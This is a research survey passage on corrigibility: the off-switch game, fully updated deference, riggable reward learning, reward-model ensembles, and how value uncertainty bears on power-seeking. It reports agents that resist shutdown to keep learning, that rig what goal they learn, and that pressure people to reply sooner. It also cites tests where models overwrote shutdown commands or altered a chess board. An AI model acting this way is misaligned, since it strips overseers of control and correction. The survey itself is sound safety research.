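*Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this the main objection to the approach. Suppose a machine has three equally likely hypotheses about what it should produce. It scores 1 if it pursues the right one and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, and people left to themselves would score 0.5 whichever is right. If the machine has to guess, it expects 1/3, so it would rather be shut down. But it can also stay on, find out from people which hypothesis is right, and then score 1. This is better than being shut down as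 long as finding out lowers its score by less than 0.5, so a machine that foresees this will protect itself now.

Making people harder to learn from doesn't seem to help. If their behaviour reveals little because it does fairly well under every remaining hypothesis, the machine could probably carry out a compromise even better. If no observation could reduce the machine's uncertainty, it will act on its mean reward.

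In the two-door example, shutdown corresponds to A and staying on corresponds to the right-hand room. Staying on is better under all three hypotheses. The machine stays on partly because it places a high value on the answer about what to produce.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the simple example of a machine that is sure people want paperclips, unsure of their favourite colour, and willing to ask. The article includes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action, which might use up scarce resources or block a railway line. The machine should therefore announce its plan to keep observing and accept a veto, as it would for anything else that is not "absolutely guaranteed to be harmless". He adds that the machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out what people actually want.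 If the prior included something 0.1 per cent worse than the truth, people would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects that, for any learning rule anyone can currently write, the mean reward at that point will be far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did the right thing, but not necessarily one that people could correct.

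The Alignment Forum post *updated deference is not a strong argument* defends Russell's position. If people's true values are among the machine's hypotheses, and the machine thinks it would serve those values better by staying on, it may be correct. On this view, the problem is a bad prior. A commenter accepts much of this but replies that many researchers want machines that accept correction because they don't expect to get the prior right, and the argument about full updating shows that uncertainty does not provide that safeguard.

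Russell's reply about harmlessness seems the strongest, because it applies the value of information to the decision to stay on. How much it achieves depends on the machine's hypotheses. If the machine sees a 5 per cent chance that staying on against people's wishes is 10 units worse, it has good reason to ask first. Uncertainty about the colour of paperclips, however great, gives it no such reason.

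Even the useful kind of uncertainty disappears once the machine concludes whether people mind being overruled. If it learns that they do, it will leave the switch alone because it now values their control. If it wrongly concludes that they don't, it has no reason left to defer. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) draws the same general contrast: oversight is a disadvantage to an agent that regards its goal as settled, whereas an agent unsure of its goal prefers to defer under the conditions of the off-switch game.

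Some recent proposals therefore build deference in directly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) turns the lesson of the off-switch game into a requirement that an assistant stay uncertain and preserve the channels through which people can correct or stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* ranks a shutdown instruction above every other task, so that no amount of success elsewhere can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate values, including obeying commands, preserving access to the off switch and telling people the truth. Such an agent would accept shutdown even when it expected to learn nothing from the instruction. The drawback is that it would also obey when people were wrong, and *Core Safety Values* shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically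 independent.

### Power over the time of the answer

The calculations so far assume that going right doesn't affect the answer the agent will receive. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli make the same assumption in their model, but they point out that a real agent might move too far away for people to reach it easily.

Suppose there are 99 states and the agent, after going right, has only a one-half chance of hearing from people in time. The right door is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.745. If the agent could ask about all the rewards before moving, it would expect 0.990, so asking first is worth about 0.245, roughly 2,500 times as much as when it was sure to hear from people later. Agreement on gaining power therefore makes asking early worthless only if the agent can still ask afterwards, and an agent that expects power to isolate it from people has a strong reason to talk to them first.

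If the agent can't ask first, though, it will go right despite the isolation, because the right door is worth more than 1/2 for any s above 0. This holds even if the agent has only a 1 per cent chance of ever being corrected.

Power may instead bring the answer sooner. If γ is 0.99 and people have a one in ten chance of replying at each step, the expected wait reduces the 0.99 that the agent expects in the room to about 0.90. If it could make them reply at the next step, it would expect 0.98. So even an agent with a strong interest in what people want can gain 0.08 by pressuring them to reply, unless pressure is a harm under one of its hypotheses.

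An agent that meets Good's conditions has no reason to avoid a free message that merely informs it. It may have a reason to avoid one that binds it, as Rob does when Alice makes mistakes, or to avoid or manipulate an answer that determines its goal.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that hold a probability distribution over values and update it with new information. Such an agent in effect selects the values it will come to have, and it may prefer some to others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the same issue for agents that act while they are still learning.

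In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which would bring a reward of 10, or a doctor, which would bring 1. The first parent's answer becomes the child's goal. If both parents are sure to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so reduces its reward by 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

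Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black and rewards it for winning with that colour. If the program can secretly reverse the reward, it will do so and lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning. Before the coin lands, the two reward functions are equally likely whether or not the program will reverse the reward, so the average doesn't change.

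A test of the parent example used a small grid. Money was one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's opinion was treated as the correct goal. If the agent asked neither parent, its goal remained an equal mixture of the two possible goals.

| What the agent believes | What it learned to do | Score on its own reckoning | Score on the correct goal | Best possible |
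|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Ask the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, banker or doctor equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent already knows what answer it would hear. It avoids asking because it values half of a banker's reward more than all of a doctor's. Good's theorem doesn't apply, since the answer would change the agent's utilities as well as its beliefs. In the first row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because only actually hearing it can give the agent the goal it wants.

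An agent that can steer what it learns about its values has a motive for power that is missing from the trade-off between mean reward and POWER in Theorem 2.7. If the parents agree and each answer is equally likely, an honest learner expects a reward of 5.5 before any penalties. An agent that could make them say "banker" would expect 10, so control over them would be worth 4.5 to it. Agreement among its current hypotheses would not limit this motive, because the agent values being able to choose between them.

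An agent told to maximise whatever reward function people will write down in an hour has an incentive to write one itself. As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose telling it to maximise the one people would have written if they had never switched it on. The agent can't change what that function is, so it can only try to find out. Agents built this way achieved the best possible scores in the table.

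The remedy is hard to combine with ordinary correction. People watching an agent work may notice something they had never thought about and want to change its goal, but a goal based on what they would have written without the agent leaves that discovery out. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out manipulation, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

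## Do real systems hold such a posterior, and what does it say about power?

Most AI systems in use hold no explicit probabilities over what they ought to value. Developers usually train an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer an answer with score r to one with score r′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r − r′)), which is 73 per cent for scores of 2 and 1. This figure is a prediction about people's choices and doesn't measure uncertainty about whether the scores are right.

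RLHF also gives the assistant little reason to stay unsure about a user's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions and hedging. Assistance-game agents, Bayesian reward models and ensembles of reward models are closer to the uncertain agents in the theorems.

### Assistants that track a hidden goal

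In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. For years these games were very small, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In 2021 Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote that existing planning methods for uncertain agents needed a lot of computation and worked only where keeping options open didn't matter.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct action earns 1 point and each mistake loses 1. Placing a block that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an assistant that considered just the immediate reward would place it only if p was above one half.

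The assistant learns the probabilities by training on houses whose plans are available to the training program. One part of its neural network learns to predict which of ten block types belongs at each location, and another learns to predict the person's next action. A tree search then uses both predictions to compare sequences of moves.

On new houses, the assistant built 27 per cent of the structure and reduced a simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, never built more than about 7 per cent. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate that expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

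This assistant has a real posterior over goals and uses it to plan. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the tree search after training, the assistant did just as well using the policy it had learned from the search. So even an agent that learned by planning under uncertainty may not use its posterior once deployed.

The posterior also covers only the design of the house, so it includes no hypothesis that the person would mind losing control of the building work. In one experiment with the standard method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting, but they don't report that this happened. Being unsure about the house would not remove this incentive, which would exist for practically any house because every correct block the person places is a point the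 assistant could have earned.

Newer assistants apply the same idea to language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that handles ambiguous requests. A language model proposes several interpretations of a request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The program simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act with that answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time.

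In a test on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. An agent at the two doors reasons the same way if it expects to hear from people later. Acting without asking is sensible when a mistake is easy to correct, but much less so when people couldn't undo it.

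These weights are not exact Bayesian probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the language model judge the fit in words because its numerical probabilities are often sensitive to typos and text length. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a similar system that prompts a language model for probabilities, then for new ones after each simulated answer. The new estimates need not follow Bayes' rule, which Good's theorem assumes. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) is closer to the theory because it updates a Bayesian posterior over goals after every human action.

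An assistant can also work without a posterior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the assistant sees the person's action and, after responding, the reward. It can learn which responses bring high rewards without assigning any probabilities to the person's preferences. If the person follows a suitable strategy, the pair eventually earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The theorems about value posteriors don't directly describe such an assistant, although it plays an assistance game.

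### Reward models with error bars

A Bayesian reward model gives each answer a distribution over scores instead of a single score. In the version *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of them, θ·z. The method starts with a bell-shaped prior over the weights θ and updates it on people's comparisons of answers. The resulting approximate posterior is also bell-shaped, with a mean and a covariance matrix C. The uncertainty in an answer's score is √(zᵀCz), which is large for answers unlike any that people have compared.

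An ensemble consists of several reward models, or several small scoring heads on one shared model, trained from different random starting points. The average of their scores is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Researchers treat the members as samples from the reward functions that fit the data, although nothing guarantees that they represent the full range of such functions.

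In both cases, the uncertainty is about which scoring rule explains people's choices. The posterior is part of the training system, and the language model trained with these scores doesn't receive it. Developers use the posterior to penalise or discard answers with uncertain scores, or to decide which comparisons to ask people for next. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that forms its posterior from a few examples supplied at the time of use, but the uncertainty is still in the reward model.

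If developers average over the posterior, the uncertainty has no effect. Some training methods sample a group of answers and reinforce each one according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. With a linear scoring head, the average advantage over the posterior equals the advantage at the posterior's mean. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore finds that the Bayesian average gives the ordinary training update. In the same way, an agent with nothing more to learn acts on its mean reward. The paper's own method uses the uncertainty by measuring how far the head's weights would have to move to reverse the sign of an advantage.

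A penalty for disagreement works differently, as an invented example with five reward models shows. Answers A and C are both harmful, with a true worth of −3. One model detects the problem with A, but none detects the problem with C.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus standard deviation | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −3 |
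| B | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 from each | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −3 |

Between A and B, the plain average picks A, while the penalised score correctly picks B. If C is available, both pick C.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found that no method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The tests cover preferences between ordinary answers, so they give little idea of how reliable the uncertainty estimates would be for a choice about gaining power.

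Someone examining a finished model can also hold a posterior over reward functions. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers which reward functions could explain a language model's behaviour, starting from a prior on which no feature matters more than any other. That prior is exchangeable over features, much like Tarsney's over outcomes. A wide posterior means that many reward functions fit the behaviour, not that the model itself is uncertain.

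### When the judges agree

Reward models trained for the same task don't always make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, by pretraining five models with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

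This diversity made ensembles useful. When the largest of these models picked the best of many summaries, a single model's pick beat the summariser's ordinary output 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90 per cent for one whose members were pretrained separately.

But all the reward models in an ensemble shared some errors. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human data, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the examples people judged, into areas where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

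Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, later proved that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Suppose four judges all give a score of 2 to a plan in which an assistant takes over a company's accounts. The plan may be worth 2, or it may be worth −3 with every judge overrating it by 5. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. We need outside evidence, or a further assumption about the errors, to determine which is true.

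Afrin and Shihab also measured how much independent information a panel provides. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their audit, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the audit measured errors against another automated judge, and noise in that yardstick looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

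More judges still helped a little. On school mathematics problems with known answers, five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). No rule for combining their scores, including one that penalised disagreement, clearly beat the plain average.

Shared errors also affect which questions a system asks people. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a household robot whose reward functions all favour using soap on the dishes never needs to ask about soap. Similarly, a method that requests human comparisons only where an ensemble disagrees will not ask about an error that all the members share. If they all overrate gaining power, the method may never ask the question that would correct them.

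### How reward models score power

To apply the theorems to an actual reward posterior, we would want to know how it scores actions that gain resources, resist shutdown or increase an assistant's influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement. It tested ten leading open reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It gave them 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded how each reward model ranked 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (individual success and ability) or communion (love and friendship).

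Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In both families, communion words were more common than agency words among the ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

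The difference came from the underlying language models, which showed the same pattern before they were turned into reward models. It also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical preference data, and it persisted as they added more data. An ensemble built entirely on Llama would therefore probably share Llama's bias, however many members it had.

The study scored words rather than actions, however. A reward model can give "success" a high score as the greatest thing in life and still give a low score to an assistant that copies itself to avoid deletion. An older paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), came closer to the subject of power. It used questions generated by a language model, such as "How do you think you could become more powerful?", to study stated desires for power and self-preservation. But it didn't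 measure actions either, since a reward model's score for a reply to such a question only shows what the model rewards an assistant for saying.

None of these studies measured how a reward posterior scores actions that acquire power. To do so, researchers could have every member of an ensemble score the same pairs of actions, alike except that one leaves the assistant with more resources or makes it harder to switch off. An agent that can learn nothing more would choose the action with the higher average score. Researchers would also need to record how many members score the power-gaining action lower, and by how much, since both affect whether it is worth asking people first. The proof about shared errors implies that they would also need human judgements of the same pairs to check whether the members were right when they agreed.

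### What models prefer and what they do

*Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred language models' utilities from their stated choices between outcomes, and labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Across models, utilities had a moderately high correlation with non-coercive power, and the correlation neither rose nor fell as models became more capable. Larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power, the kind that requires physical force.

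The split suggests that these models' stated preferences depend on how an AI gains power as well as how much it gains. The same distinction mattered in the cure example. But the study assigns each model a single utility function, so it cannot show whether the model considers several hypotheses about its values or would ask anyone before acting.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews tests in which models worked through mathematics problems and were then told to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. In another test, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. The models may have acted this way because they value staying on or having power, or only because they learned to finish tasks. So these tests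 don't reveal a posterior over values, and neither does a model's statement that it dislikes coercion.

### Goals inside a planner

Turner later doubted whether the theorems describe trained systems at all, since a system trained with reward need not pursue reward. For example, training rewarded the assistant that learned to answer in lists for writing them. A habit of writing lists is enough to explain its behavior, without supposing that it works out which answer will score highest.

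A critic had put a version of this objection to Turner. The best possible policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, so studying it may teach us little about real agents. Also, what matters after training is the goals a system has learned, which may look quite unlike reward functions. For instance, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules and hardly ever learn to plan for outcomes. Turner first replied that optimal policies were a simplified problem worth solving before the realistic one. A capable agent need not be optimal to notice that most goals are easier to achieve if it isn't shut down, since people can notice this too.

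Turner later accepted the criticism and called the failure to listen to it a serious error. On Turner's revised view, the theorems are interesting as results about utility functions inside a planner, defined over the planner's own picture of the world. This fits the conclusion from the Dreamland example that counting states is informative only if the agent's goals depend on the differences between them. Turner and Tadepalli's result is less exposed to the criticism, because it requires only that changing the reward in training changes what the trained system does.

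The objection doesn't apply to an agent built to maximise expected reward under an explicit posterior. When the Minecraft assistant uses its tree search, it predicts the rewards of possible moves from its probabilities over houses and chooses accordingly, so the reward function is part of its planning. The same is true of REVOIR, although a language model estimates the rewards. In these systems, whether the value hypotheses agree on gaining power directly affects what the system will do.

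A language model can be trained on a reward signal from a Bayesian reward model or an ensemble. If every reward function in the posterior or ensemble gives high scores to answers that gain influence, we can predict that training will reinforce such answers. Whether the trained model then seeks influence in a new situation depends on what it learned and how that generalises beyond the training data. It may have learned a goal and some uncertainty about that goal, but the reward model's posterior does not describe either.

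Even the planners to which the objection doesn't apply have had little opportunity to seek power. REVOIR looks ahead only as far as one answer and one correction, so it gives no value to a position whose benefits would come many steps later. The Minecraft assistant plans further ahead, but its world has no off switch, and blocks are the only things to own.
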